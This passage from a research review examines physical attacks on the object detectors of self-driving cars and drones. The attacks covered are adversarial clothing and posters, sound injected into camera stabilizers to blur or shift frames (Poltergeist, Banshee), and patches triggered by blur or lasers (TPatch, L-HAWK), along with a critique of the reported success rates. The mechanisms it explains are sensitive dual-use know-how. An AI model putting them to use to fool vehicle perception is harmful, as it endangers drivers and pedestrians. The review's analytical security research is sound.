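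Later work tried to remove these limits. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) sewed T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth covered in a repeating pattern, so that some of the pattern would face the camera from any side. The clothes fooled person detectors in physical tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 physical trials of a worn patch at each combination of distance and angle, with high success rates across the range. All these tests used only a camera, with no lidar as a check.

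Vehicles are large and expensive to cover, so researchers have often used simulators to compute patterns for them. According to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), these patterns may be hard to use on real vehicles because simulators contain few car models and scenes. The study uses photographs of real scenes instead.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested patches on trucks in the CARLA driving simulator and printed others for real vehicles and people. They show pictures of detections from both tests but give no success rates. Their measurements come from patches placed digitally on standard photo collections. They computed a patch using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, a detector they hadn't used to make it. SSD's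 mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes, was 32.1 with the patch and 56.9 with a plain grey one, which controls for the effect of covering part of the object. The evidence that the patch works on other detectors is thin, since it comes from only one unseen detector.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, object to using mean average precision to measure danger. This metric normally counts a person as detected only if the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area they cover. If a patch shrinks the detector's box to the top 40% of a pedestrian, the overlap is 0.4 and the pedestrian counts as missed, yet a car would still brake for the smaller box. The same happens if a patch breaks one box into several small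 ones. The usual attack success rate has this flaw too.

Cao and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which a person is hidden only if no box touches them. One earlier patch, made on YOLO v2 and tested on YOLO v3, had a success rate of 52.3% by the usual count and 36.2% by the new one. The new figure isn't always lower, because the new rule counts a whole image as a success if the patch hides even one person in it.

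They also found that patches made from ordinary low-resolution photographs work less well on driving images, where pedestrians take up much less of the picture. Even under the strict rule, a patch made on YOLO v2 with the earlier method succeeded in 35.9% of images, averaged over seven driving collections. Their own method, designed for small pedestrians, raised this to 47.7%. The team pasted the patches digitally onto every person in the images, so these figures share some of the weaknesses that Hingun and colleagues found in pasted signs.

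### Less conspicuous patterns

Most of the patterns described so far are easy to notice. Zhao and colleagues had already tried to make theirs blend in by tinting the stickers red like the sign. Outdoors, the red stickers succeeded in only about 30% of frames on each detector, while their other designs succeeded in more than half on YOLO v3 and roughly 80% on Faster R-CNN.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept their patch to the edge of the sign so that the symbol stayed readable, and matched the patch's colour and texture to the background. They report success rates of up to 90%, and they photographed printed versions from several distances and angles. But they attacked sign classifiers, which receive an image of the sign alone, so the Illinois group's 2017 objection applies here too.

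Image generators offered another way to make patterns look ordinary. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to produce posters that resemble a logo or graffiti but that detectors report as a road sign. An earlier method often left the word "STOP" in the picture, and 68% of the people they asked took its images for real signs. A detector that reads such a picture as a stop sign is making a mistake that people make too, so Ma and colleagues designed their posters to leave out features like the word "STOP".

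The team printed the posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The detector, YOLO v5, reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. A poster designed to pass for a 5 km/h limit sign succeeded in at least 96% of frames in all three conditions. When the team ran head-on footage of the stop-sign poster through six other detectors, the success rate ranged from 64% on YOLO v4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN. This is better evidence that an attack transfers to other detectors than most studies offer, because the posters were physical and the detectors had quite different designs.

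Ma and colleagues also tested the SIB poster digitally on eight detectors. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLO v3, the network it was made for, but in no more than 20.4% on any other. Its average was 17.0%, compared with 82.7% for the new posters. Zhao and colleagues had reported a much higher rate on Mask R-CNN, 56.2% against the 6.7% that Ma and colleagues measured. However, Zhao and colleagues had filmed their poster outdoors, whereas the new test placed small copies of it in photographs, and the two teams may have used different versions of the detector. It is therefore uncertain how well the SIB poster works on other detectors on a road, but it clearly works much better on YOLO v3.

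### Patterns on people who move

Still pictures leave out much of what happens as a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, such as the legs swinging, the body turning and parked cars blocking part of the view. For *MotionPatch* (2026), Wang, Long and colleagues rebuilt real driving scenes in three dimensions from camera and lidar recordings, including Waymo's, and added animated pedestrians wearing a printed pattern. The attack succeeded in 85.0% of cases against YOLO v5 in the Waymo scenes. It averaged 72.9% over three collections of scenes and three detectors, while 14 earlier methods averaged between 19.4% and 43.6%, including 39.7% for the cloth pattern of Hu and colleagues.

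The comparison favours the new method, because the team made its pattern in the same kind of rebuilt scenes they used for testing, though not the same ones. Leaving movement out while computing the pattern is a better test of its effect, and this lowered success against YOLO v5 from 85.0% to 59.8%.

Patterns transferred better to detectors that resembled the one they were made on. A pattern made on YOLO v5 succeeded in 80.9% of cases on YOLO26, a 2026 model from the same family, and in 69.0% on Faster R-CNN. It succeeded in only 36.5% on RT-DETR, which has a different design. On four detectors that detect whatever a written query describes, success ranged from 19.1% to 39.8%. These figures all come from the rebuilt scenes.

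The team also filmed a real person walking in the printed pattern. YOLO v5 detected the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With the best earlier pattern, it detected the person in 55.7% of frames at night, and with every earlier pattern it did so in more than 20% by day. This was a white-box test, since the team had used YOLO v5 to make the pattern. At 20 frames a second, 7.5% is one or two detections a second. The tracker that Shen and colleagues used for stop signs needed four frames of detection to start a track, so a similar tracker might pick up the person late or not at all. Wang and colleagues measured only the detector's output.

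## Sound as a way to blur the camera image, from 2015

Since 2015, researchers have also studied attacks that leave the scene unchanged and use sound to disturb inertial sensors, the chips that some cameras use to cancel shake. The early work was on drones and toy cars. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) then showed that sound could make a camera blur its pictures so badly that object detectors missed cars and pedestrians, or reported ones that were not there. The test camera was a phone, and it is still uncertain whether the cameras in production cars contain the part that the attack depends on.

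### Why sound can look like motion

An inertial sensor contains a microscopic weight on springs. In an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, the weight lags behind when the chip speeds up. The chip detects this shift as a change in capacitance, an electrical quantity that depends on the gap between two surfaces. In a gyroscope, which measures rotation, the weight vibrates constantly. When the chip turns, the weight also moves sideways, and the distance it moves shows how fast the chip is rotating.

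Both chips measure the position of a weight and infer motion from it, so anything else that moves the weight can give the same reading. Ordinary noise barely moves it. But a weight on springs has a natural rate of vibration, and small pushes at that rate add up. In Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, Kevin Fu, one of the Poltergeist researchers, compares the effect to an opera singer shattering a wine glass with the right note. For these sensors, the right pitch is usually too high for people to hear, and sound at that pitch can make the weight vibrate even when the chip is still.

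The chip reads the weight's position only at intervals, so a fast swing back and forth, which should average out to no motion, can instead look like a slow, steady movement. A fast wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly or stand still for the same reason. The rest of the device is designed to treat a slow, steady signal as real motion. A good filter would remove the fast vibration before the chip takes its readings, but Ji and colleagues note that the circuits in these sensors don't handle it properly.

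In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues used sound to jam a drone's gyroscope, and the drone crashed. They had no control over the sensor's output. Two years later, in *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to precisely control the output of accelerometers. *Light Commands* (2020), which reviews this research, attributes their success to aliasing (the film-wheel effect) and to clipping, in which a circuit cuts off a signal that is too strong for it.

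Trippel and colleagues demonstrated their method on a toy car controlled by a phone's movements. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Injected and Delivered* that the toy car needed false readings in only one direction, whereas most control systems use readings in both. They found ways to manipulate gyroscopes as well as accelerometers, and tested them on 25 devices with sensors from several manufacturers. *Light Commands* also mentions an attack on software that combines several kinds of motion sensor, so a second kind of sensor does not guarantee protection.

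### From a false reading to a blurred frame

A camera gathers light for a short time, called the exposure, and any movement during it smears the picture. Stabilizers reduce the smear. *DeepOIS* (2021) describes the optical kind common in phones, in which a gyroscope measures the shake and small electromagnetic motors move the lens to counteract it. Mechanical stabilizers move the whole camera, and electronic ones work in software. According to *Stitching Stabilizer* (2016), the simplest electronic version crops each picture slightly and shifts the crop to cancel the shake, which requires no gyroscope. Only a stabilizer that uses an inertial sensor can respond to a false reading from one.

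In the Poltergeist attack, sound makes the inertial sensor register motion when the camera is steady. The stabilizer moves the lens, or shifts the picture, to cancel that motion. Because there is no real motion to cancel, the correction moves the image during the exposure, and the detector receives a blurred frame. On a moving car, the sensor's output is the sum of the real and false motion. The stabilizer corrects the real motion properly, so only the false motion causes blur.

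Ji and colleagues describe the blurred frame as an average of many shifted copies of the sharp one. For the pixel in row i and column j,

B(i, j) = [ X(i + u₀, j + v₀) + X(i + u₁, j + v₁) + … + X(i + uₙ, j + vₙ) ] / (n + 1)

Here X is the sharp picture and B is the blurred one. The exposure is divided into n + 1 moments, and u and v are how far down and across the image is shifted at each moment.

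Suppose a row of seven pixels has the values 0, 0, 90, 90, 90, 0, 0, a bright object on a dark road. If the image spends a third of the exposure one pixel to the left, a third in place and a third one pixel to the right, each new value is the average of three neighbours, and the row becomes 0, 30, 60, 90, 60, 30, 0. The jump of 90 at each edge of the object has become a ramp with steps of 30. Averaging over five positions gives 18, 36, 54, 54, 54, 36, 18, which reduces the steps to 18 and the object's brightness by 40%. Detectors rely heavily on edges, so their confidence falls as the blur grows. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, YOLO v3 detected a car with a confidence of 0.997 in the sharp picture and 0.919 after a slight blur, but detected nothing after a medium blur.

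Blur can also produce a shape that was not in the scene. For example, two bright posts with a dark gap between them might have brightness values of 0, 90, 0, 90, 0. Averaging over three positions turns these into 30, 30, 60, 30, 30, so the brightest point is where the gap was.

Real smears are slightly stronger than these figures, because the pixel values in an image file don't rise in proportion to the light. The *TPatch* attack, by Zhu and colleagues, uses such a blur to activate a printed patch. They convert the values to light before averaging, then convert them back. With this correction, the first row becomes roughly 0, 55, 75, 90, 75, 55, 0.

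The shape of the smear depends on the false motion. A false sideways or vertical movement smears the whole picture in one direction, and a false roll smears it along arcs that lengthen towards the edges. If the sensor reports that the camera is moving forwards or backwards, the smear runs towards or away from the centre. For sideways movement Ji and colleagues derive its length s:

s = f × a × T² / (2d)

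A camera with acceleration a moves a distance of ½aT² during an exposure of length T. The smear in the image is f/d times that movement, where f is the focal length of the lens and d is the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure quadruples the smear. A sign 40 metres away smears only a quarter as much as one at 10 metres, so it is harder for sideways blur to hide a sign at the distance where a car has to start braking. The length of the arcs from a false roll doesn't depend on distance.

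### What the simulations found

Ji and colleagues first tested the idea on a computer, blurring 200 photographs from each of two driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. They used four public detectors and the one in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They counted six kinds of object as relevant to driving: people, cars, trucks, buses, traffic lights and stop signs. Apollo's detector covers only the first four.

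For each picture, a search program tested a blur on the detector and used the output from all its tests so far to choose the next blur. In a hiding attack, it tried to lower the product of two scores, one for whether a box contains an object and one for the object's type. A car that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a product of 0.72, and it disappears from the output once blur pushes the product below the detector's threshold. The program also favoured weak blurs, which take less sound to produce. In an appearing attack, it tried to raise the score of a new object. It avoided boxes that overlapped existing ones, so that a real car with a changed label would not count as a new object.

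The team describes this as a black-box attack, but the program needs the detector's confidence scores, which outsiders can't see. An attacker would need a copy of the car's software, or would have to hope that a blur found on another detector would also work on the car's. The team also assumes that the attacker can buy and study a camera of the same model.

The table gives success rates on the BDD100K photographs. The results on KITTI were similar.

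| Detector | Hiding | Appearing, any object | Appearing, chosen object | Altering, into anything else | Altering, into a chosen object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 100% | 69.5% | 16.6% | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| YOLO v4 | 100% | 93.0% | 34.3% | 98.1% | 32.3% |
| YOLO v5 | 100% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 99.6% | 34.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 97.4% | 37.9% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Apollo | 100% | 91.2% | 40.2% | 67.0% | 16.6% |

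The paper's summary gives success rates of 100% for hiding, 87.9% for appearing and 95.1% for altering attacks. An appearing attack counted as a success if any of the six relevant objects appeared. An altering attack counted if a relevant object turned into an irrelevant one, such as a car into a bird, or the reverse. The 87.9% and 95.1% figures are averages over the four public detectors, and on Apollo altering was clearly harder.

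Hiding is the easiest of the three attacks because blur destroys information everywhere in the picture. A patch can fail to suppress one of the many boxes that cover a sign, but blur weakens the evidence behind all of them at once, and more blur weakens it further. Patches have the advantage in an appearing attack because they can carry whatever pattern the attacker wants. The search program for the sound attack could vary only four numbers, three false accelerations and a false roll. The attack could only rearrange light that was already in the scene, so it needed something there that would smear into the right shape.

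Success rates varied widely by type of object. On BDD100K, the program created a car in 57.5% to 90.5% of attempts, depending on the detector, but a stop sign in only 1.0% to 3.1%. On KITTI, the highest rate for stop signs was 16.5%, on Faster R-CNN, and the rates on the other three public detectors were 5.5% or lower. The university's article on the work gives a different impression. It says the attack can turn blur into people, stop signs or whatever the attacker wants, and reports Fu saying that a driverless car could be made to detect a stop sign where there is none. This is possible, but it was rare in the published simulations.

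The hiding attack scored 100% against every detector and every type of object, so the test couldn't show which detector resists blur best, or whether stop signs are harder to hide than trucks. A heavy enough blur will hide anything, so the attack's success on a real camera depends on how much blur it can produce there. The simulation assumed an ideal stabilizer that exactly mirrors the motion its sensor reports, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that real ones are more complicated.

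The success rates varied little with weather, road type or image resolution. Appearing and altering attacks succeeded slightly less often at night, when there is less light for the blur to rearrange.

### A phone in a moving car

For the road test, the team mounted a Samsung phone in a car as the camera and placed a speaker close to it. The phone has both optical and electronic stabilization, guided by an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The team drove through the city at 20 to 30 km/h and chose four scenes. In each, they took a clear picture, sent it to a server that searched for a suitable blur, then played the sound and recorded five seconds of video. They ran Faster R-CNN on the recordings afterwards. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack reached its goal.

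| Scene | Hiding | Appearing | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car into bus, 81.4% |
| City crossroad | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car into boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light into person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car into person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

In the car, the team aimed for one particular object each time, so the last row is comparable to the simulated results for a chosen object, not to the simulated 87.9% and 95.1%. On Faster R-CNN, the simulated chosen-object results were 37.9% and 40.9% for appearing attacks on the two collections, and 20.5% and 30.6% for altering attacks. The real blur did at least as well as the simulated one, which supports the team's model of how the blur forms.

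The sample is small, however. The 1,800 frames come from only twelve videos, one for each attack in each scene, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The goals also differed between scenes, so the averages mix easy and hard tasks. Ji and colleagues give no detection rates for the same scenes without sound. This omission matters little for a car directly ahead, which Faster R-CNN would normally detect, but more for a person further away.

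A self-driving car's tracker could also keep following some objects that the attack hides from the detector. The tracker in Shen and colleagues' software chain drops a stop sign only after the detector misses it in 40 frames in a row. On the campus road, the detector found the target car in about seven of the 150 frames. A tracker with that rule would have kept the car throughout if those frames were evenly spaced, but not if they all came at the start. At the crossroad and in the tunnel, the detector never found the car, and five seconds is long enough for such a tracker to drop it.

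The speaker's position also limits the result. The paper discusses attackers who place speakers beside the road or attach them to the victim's car, but the driving tests used neither. The team measured how the effect weakened with distance, but only up to 1.2 metres. To test whether ordinary noise could interfere, they played white noise, speech and plain tones to the phone at the same volume, and none of these changed the sensor's readings much.

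As in the early sticker tests, a person was driving, so the detector's mistakes could not affect the car. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots, and conclude that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the system level. Fu similarly says that whether a car would drive into an object hidden by blur depends on much more, including "the software stack".

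The journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023, in print 2024), adds two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF. These networks find the lane markings a car steers by, so blur could affect steering as well as braking. Lidar helps less here than with obstacles because painted lines are flat. If the camera loses the lines, the car has to rely on a map or on how strongly the paint reflects the lidar's laser.

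### Stabilizers in car cameras

Ji and colleagues state that autonomous vehicles, like phones and sports cameras, commonly use stabilizers with inertial sensors. The only source they cite for vehicles is a supplier's web page titled "Inertial measurement unit". Cars also use such units for other purposes, notably to work out their position, so having one doesn't show that a car's camera uses it. The university's article says that most modern cameras have optical stabilization, "from smartphones to autonomous cars", without saying which cars.

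Industry material suggests the opposite, though only indirectly. STMicroelectronics, which makes both gyroscopes and image sensors, writes that a broad range of consumer devices use gyroscope-guided stabilization, and mentions driver assistance as a market for its image sensors. In 2023, a speaker at AutoSens, a conference on car sensors, presented an optical stabilizer for car cameras as an innovation and argued that vibration and bumps blurred the video that cars recorded at the time. This suggests that stabilizers were not yet standard.

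Flaherty reports in *MEMS auto-focus actuator for camera sensors* that the supplier MEMS Drive had developed an optical stabilizer aimed at driver-assistance and driverless cars, but that the part it was developing with a customer in the car industry was an autofocus module. In 2024 Sheba Microsystems announced what it called the world's first autofocus camera for cars. If that is right, car cameras until then had fixed focus, and probably few had lenses that moved to cancel shake. A plausible engineering reason is that a moving lens makes it harder to work out an object's position from its place in the picture, because that calculation requires the exact direction of the lens.

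The sources cited here neither identify a production driving camera with a stabilizer guided by an inertial sensor nor rule one out. A car maker could also add electronic stabilization in software, using readings from a motion sensor elsewhere in the car, and this would not show up in a description of the camera. Ji and colleagues wrote that "it's not clear what products today are at risk" and that they had modelled the attack to help protect future vehicles. The Poltergeist attack, as they describe it, would not work on a camera without stabilization guided by an inertial sensor.

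### Cameras with no stabilizer

*Giving AI a Headache*, a 2026 study from Los Alamos National Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether sound could degrade detection by shaking a camera that has no stabilizer. The researchers fixed a webcam rigidly to a speaker and filmed 100 photographs on a monitor for three seconds each, with and without sound. They then ran a recent detector, YOLO11, on the videos. They used audible sound, which travels further and bends round obstacles more easily than the higher-frequency ultrasound used in Poltergeist.

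At most pitches the sound made little difference. It did the most harm in two narrow ranges, where the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by over 7%. The researchers suspect the autofocus mechanism, in which a light lens can slide back and forth. They also show examples of all three kinds of error, including one in which the detector misses a group of zebras and reports part of a road as a person.

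These effects are much smaller than those in Poltergeist. One likely reason is that there was no stabilizer to turn a false reading into a larger movement, so the sound had to move the lens or the camera directly. Another is that the researchers played steady tones and did not search for the worst blur for each picture. The two studies also used different cameras, detectors and pictures, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

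The measure also doesn't reliably show how many objects the detector missed. The researchers define the detection rate as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that disappears leaves no detection to count, while a phantom object counts if its confidence is high enough. The true share of missed objects could therefore be higher or lower than the 10% figure implies.

The experiment also does not support the researchers' suggestion that such attacks could work from further away, because the camera was attached to the speaker and vibration reached it through solid contact as well as through the air. The researchers tested one model of camera and say they would like to compare several. If autofocus was the weak point, the result may not apply to cars, whose cameras have mostly had fixed lenses. But the researchers also name the image sensor's mounting and the camera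 housing as parts that could vibrate, and a car camera has both.

### Cameras on gimbals

Drones offer a clearer case, because many of them carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the camera level and steady. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on drones that follow a person or a vehicle. Sound makes the gyroscope report a false rotation, and the gimbal responds by turning the camera, which shifts everything in the frame. The gimbal turns too slowly to cause much blur, and the attack doesn't depend on blur.

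The tracker is designed for objects that move smoothly from one frame to the next, so it looks for its target near the last position. If the whole view shifts, another person may be where the tracker is looking. The drone then follows the wrong person or loses its target.

Li and colleagues simulated two commercial gimbals with five trackers, in scenes with two pedestrians or two vehicles. The attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials. The tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% and lost its target in 18.6%. Without an attack, four of the five trackers never switched or lost their target, and the fifth switched in 11.1% of trials. In strong, gusty wind, that fifth tracker lost its target in 75% of trials but never switched, so camera shaking alone does not explain the switches under attack.

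Physical trials on an industrial drone gave similar figures, with disruption in 95.5% and a switch in 79.1%. Most were bench trials, half with a vibrating device touching the gimbal and half with a nearby speaker, and both setups had about the same success. In flight tests, a device attached to the hovering drone caused disruption in 80% of trials and a switch in 60% while the drone ran its manufacturer's closed tracking software. Li and colleagues did not test a speaker on the ground against a drone in the air. Their method also requires a second person or vehicle near the target and up-to-date information on where everything is.

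More advanced trackers were not safer. A tracker that corrects for an unsteady camera switched targets more often than a simpler tracker of the same type, in 68.5% of trials compared with 59.3% on the first gimbal, and in 61.1% compared with 55.6% on the second. Trackers that also compare appearance did even worse on average. Li and colleagues explain that a robust tracker is better at holding on to an object, including the wrong one, whereas a weaker tracker loses the target. Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second made the attack less successful, because the view moved less between frames.

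Li and colleagues did not test cars. A typical car's forward camera sits in a fixed mount behind the windscreen, so this attack would have no gimbal to turn. A car also tracks everything around it instead of following one target, so a switch between two pedestrians would matter less than it does to a drone, as long as the car still stopped for both. The result shows a kind of failure that would not have appeared in the tests on stop signs and pedestrians. In those tests, researchers counted the frames in which the detector made a mistake. In the drone trials, the detector could find both people correctly in every frame and the drone could still follow the wrong one.

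## Patches that act only when the image is blurred, 2023

An ordinary adversarial patch can mislead every car that passes it, so a test car with patch-detection software may find it before the intended target arrives. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, Zhu and colleagues presented *TPatch*, a printed patch that leaves a detector's output almost unchanged while the picture is clear. When sound disturbs the camera's image stabilizer and blurs the picture, the patch makes the detector miss a sign or report one that isn't there. In the team's example, most cars drive past a roadside patch normally, but a car that the attacker targets with sound detects a nonexistent stop sign, brakes hard and causes a collision.

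### How one print can have two effects

Blur changes the pixel values that a detector works from. Suppose a pattern has stripes one pixel wide with light levels of 90 and 0. If the image is shifted by one pixel for half of the exposure, every pixel records 45 and the stripes disappear. The detector can therefore give a different answer for the blurred pattern than for the sharp one.

Zhu and colleagues computed each patch with two opposed aims. A hiding patch on a stop sign had to make the detector's stop-sign score as low as possible in blurred pictures, but keep the score high and the box fitted to the sign in clear ones. An appearing patch had to make the detector report a stop sign in blurred pictures and nothing in clear ones. They tried altering attacks only on image classifiers, which had to give the attacker's label to a blurred picture and the original label to a clear one. Since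 one set of pixels has to serve both aims, the patch is a compromise. The computation also averages over random changes in size, rotation and colour, as expectation over transformation does.

The print remains visible. The team made it look like an ordinary picture, such as a cartoon character, but acknowledged that an alert person might still notice it.

A normal drive past such a patch may show nothing wrong, so a clean result from an inspection car is weak evidence that a poster is harmless. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *L-HAWK*, using a later patch activated by laser light instead of sound. Three published patch-detection tools flagged 2.5% to 4.7% of cases when the patch was inactive and 99% to 100% when it was active.

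### Results on driving photographs

For the simulations, Zhu and colleagues pasted patches onto 2,000 driving photographs that they had not used to make the patches. They counted an attack as a success only if it worked in the blurred version of a photograph and had no effect in the clear one. By this measure, hiding succeeded in 88.4% of cases and appearing in 91.9%, averaged over YOLO v3, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Hiding succeeded least often on Faster R-CNN, at 79.4%.

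The patch attack is far more successful at creating false objects than Poltergeist, which used blur alone and rarely created a stop sign. The patch supplies the shapes and colours of the false object, so much less has to come from the blur.

The altering attack succeeded an average of 85.7% of the time across eight classifiers. This is weaker evidence about cars, because the classifiers were general ones trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and the team did not try the altering attack on the road. Success also depended heavily on the label the attacker wanted. On one classifier, the attack succeeded over 99% of the time when that label was "traffic light" and 0.04% of the time when it was "trolleybus".

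Patches made for one network worked unevenly on others. The success rate averaged 86% between YOLO v3 and YOLO v5, which have similar designs, but 49% between either of them and Faster R-CNN. As in Jia and colleagues' tests, all the detectors had been trained on the same photographs, which makes transfer easier.

The simulations may also overstate how often the patches work, as Hingun and colleagues found for other patches pasted onto pictures. The road tests are better evidence of this.

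### Closed roads and the best-window measure

For the road tests, the team mounted a phone on a self-driving development vehicle about 2.8 metres long and one metre wide. The vehicle drove towards a patch at 5 km/h, starting about 15 metres away and stopping one or two metres short of it. A server ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues scored these recordings by the best window, which is the highest share of successful frames in any run of, say, 150 consecutive frames in a clip. The table shows the averages for the three detectors the patches were made for and for the other detectors the team tried on the same clips.

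| Attack and detector | Best 50 frames | Best 100 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, same detector | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hiding, another detector | 100% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Appearing, same detector | 100% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Appearing, another detector | 85.3% | 71.8% | 64.2% |

Measuring success over consecutive frames makes sense because a tracker responds to runs of detections or misses. But the measure counts only the best 150 frames of clips that had about 300, so it leaves out the half of each clip where the attack worked worst. An average of 86.4% over the best half could mean anywhere from about 43% to 86% over all frames, and a perfect score for hiding could mean anywhere from 50% to 100%.

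The reported success rate also depends on the length of the window. In a single drive, the appearing patch for Faster R-CNN succeeded in all of its best 50 frames (100%), 90 of its best 100 (90%) and 96 of its best 150 (64%). Over the whole clip, the rate could be as low as 32%. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues reported the rate for all frames as well as for the best window of 100, so readers can compare the two.

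The measure also leaves out where in the car's approach to the sign the window fell. At 5 km/h, 150 frames cover about seven metres of road. A car at 25 miles per hour covers seven metres in about 0.6 seconds and would have to start braking about 18 metres from a stop sign, before the point where these recordings began. The hiding result therefore doesn't show whether the patch would work at the distance where a car at that speed needs to see the sign.

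Blur alone did not account for the hiding. In a control test with similar sound but no patch, the detector missed the stop sign in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames. But the control sign had no sticker, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. That distinction matters because the hiding patches worked almost as well on detectors they weren't made for. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the patch destroys features of the stop sign that every detector relies on.

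### Phones, short range and low speed

The cameras were two phones with image stabilizers, a Samsung and an iPhone, and they gave similar results. It is uncertain whether production driving cameras have the kind of stabilizer that the sound must disturb. The attacker also needs a camera of the same model as the target's to learn what blur the sound will cause.

Most tests used a sound source inside the vehicle, close to the phone. The team also tried a source on a following car, about one metre away, and one at the roadside. From the roadside, hiding succeeded in all of the best 50 frames at up to 6 metres and in 70% at 7 metres. The success rate for appearing fell from 98% at 5 metres to 74% at 6 and 48% at 7.

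A car at 25 miles per hour would spend about 1.1 seconds within 6 metres of a roadside source, or about 21 frames at 20 frames a second. Shen and colleagues' tracker needs four detections to start following a sign, so a phantom sign could register in that time. The tracker drops a sign only after 40 misses, so it would keep a real sign that it had already found. Zhang, Luo and colleagues similarly note in their survey of sensor attacks that tracking can turn an error that comes and goes between frames into a continuous one. An attack that makes a false sign appear can therefore work even if it fails in some frames, whereas a few detections of a real sign can undo an attack meant to hide it.

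For safety, Zhu and colleagues ran their tests at no more than 15 km/h. They acknowledged that they had studied detectors rather than whole driving systems, and planned a closed-loop simulation.

### Could ordinary driving set the patch off?

If bumps or speed blurred the picture enough to activate the patch, ordinary cars would react to it and the attack would lose its main advantage. Zhu and colleagues first tested this in simulation. They measured the blur in recordings from a car driving at 40 to 60 km/h in low light, then applied the same amount to 500 pictures with an appearing patch, which did not activate in any of them. A much stronger blur, which they matched to a speed of 200 to 300 km/h, activated the patch in 5.2% of pictures.

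The researchers imitated vibration with blurs of other strengths and directions. On average, 1% of these blurs activated the patch, and almost all of those that did resembled the intended blur.

On the road, the team drove past the patches without sound at up to 15 km/h and on three kinds of surface. The false-trigger rate was 0.6% for hiding and 1.1% for appearing in the speed tests, and 0.2% and 2.2% in the surface tests. These figures also come from the best 150 frames, which here means the stretch with the most false triggers, so the rate over a whole drive was probably lower. Even 2.2% is only about three frames in 150, fewer than Shen and colleagues' tracker needs to register a sign.

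The tests don't show what would happen at normal road speeds. The phone's stabilizer was also working normally and cancelled part of the shake. A camera without a stabilizer would record more blur on a rough road, so the low rates may not apply to it.

### Follow-ups with light instead of sound

No one appears to have independently repeated the *TPatch* experiments. The 59% success rate that *L-HAWK* cites for *TPatch* at 7 metres is the average of the 70% and 48% that Zhu and colleagues had published, not a new measurement. The 2026 sound study *Giving AI a Headache* used a webcam and no patch. Other teams have designed patches with triggers other than sound. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), ultraviolet light, which people can't see, makes ink on a road sign glow so that the software misreads the sign.

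*L-HAWK*, the closest successor to *TPatch*, doesn't need a stabilizer. Many cameras expose a picture one row at a time, so a pulsed laser can colour only some of the rows. The resulting stripe activates the patch, as blur does in *TPatch*. Liu and colleagues note that camera sensors used by Tesla and by Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, expose pictures this way. This removes the main reason to doubt that triggered patches could affect production cars, though the attacker has to keep a laser aimed at the camera.

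Liu and colleagues tested a dashcam, a webcam, a depth camera and an iPhone. For a parked vehicle, they report average success rates of 99.8% for the hiding attack and 88.4% for the appearing attack over the best 150 frames. Both figures combine frames with the laser, where the attack should work, and frames without it, where the detector should behave normally. In the frames with the laser, the appearing attack averaged about 79%, and only 23.3% on the iPhone against YOLO v3.

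The team then drove towards the patch with the dashcam, keeping the laser about 50 metres from the vehicle. At 5 km/h, over the best 150 frames on the detectors it was made for, the appearing attack succeeded 44% of the time on average and the hiding attack 98%. Liu and colleagues think the green stripe itself helps hide a stop sign by destroying its red colour, so the patch may be responsible for less of the hiding effect.

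At higher speeds the vehicle covered the last 15 metres in too few frames to fill a 150-frame window, so the team reported the rate over all usable frames. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding attacks and from 85.3% to 52% for appearing attacks. The 50 km/h figures are based on only 25 frames per attack. The 50-metre distance applies to the laser, not the patch. In the parked tests, an appearing patch had almost no effect more than 12 metres from the dashcam because it took up too few pixels.

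Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a small robot programmed to stop when it recognized a stop sign, and report an average success rate above 80%. Unlike the *TPatch* recordings, this test included a machine acting on the detector's output, but the robot's stopping rule was much simpler than a car's planner.

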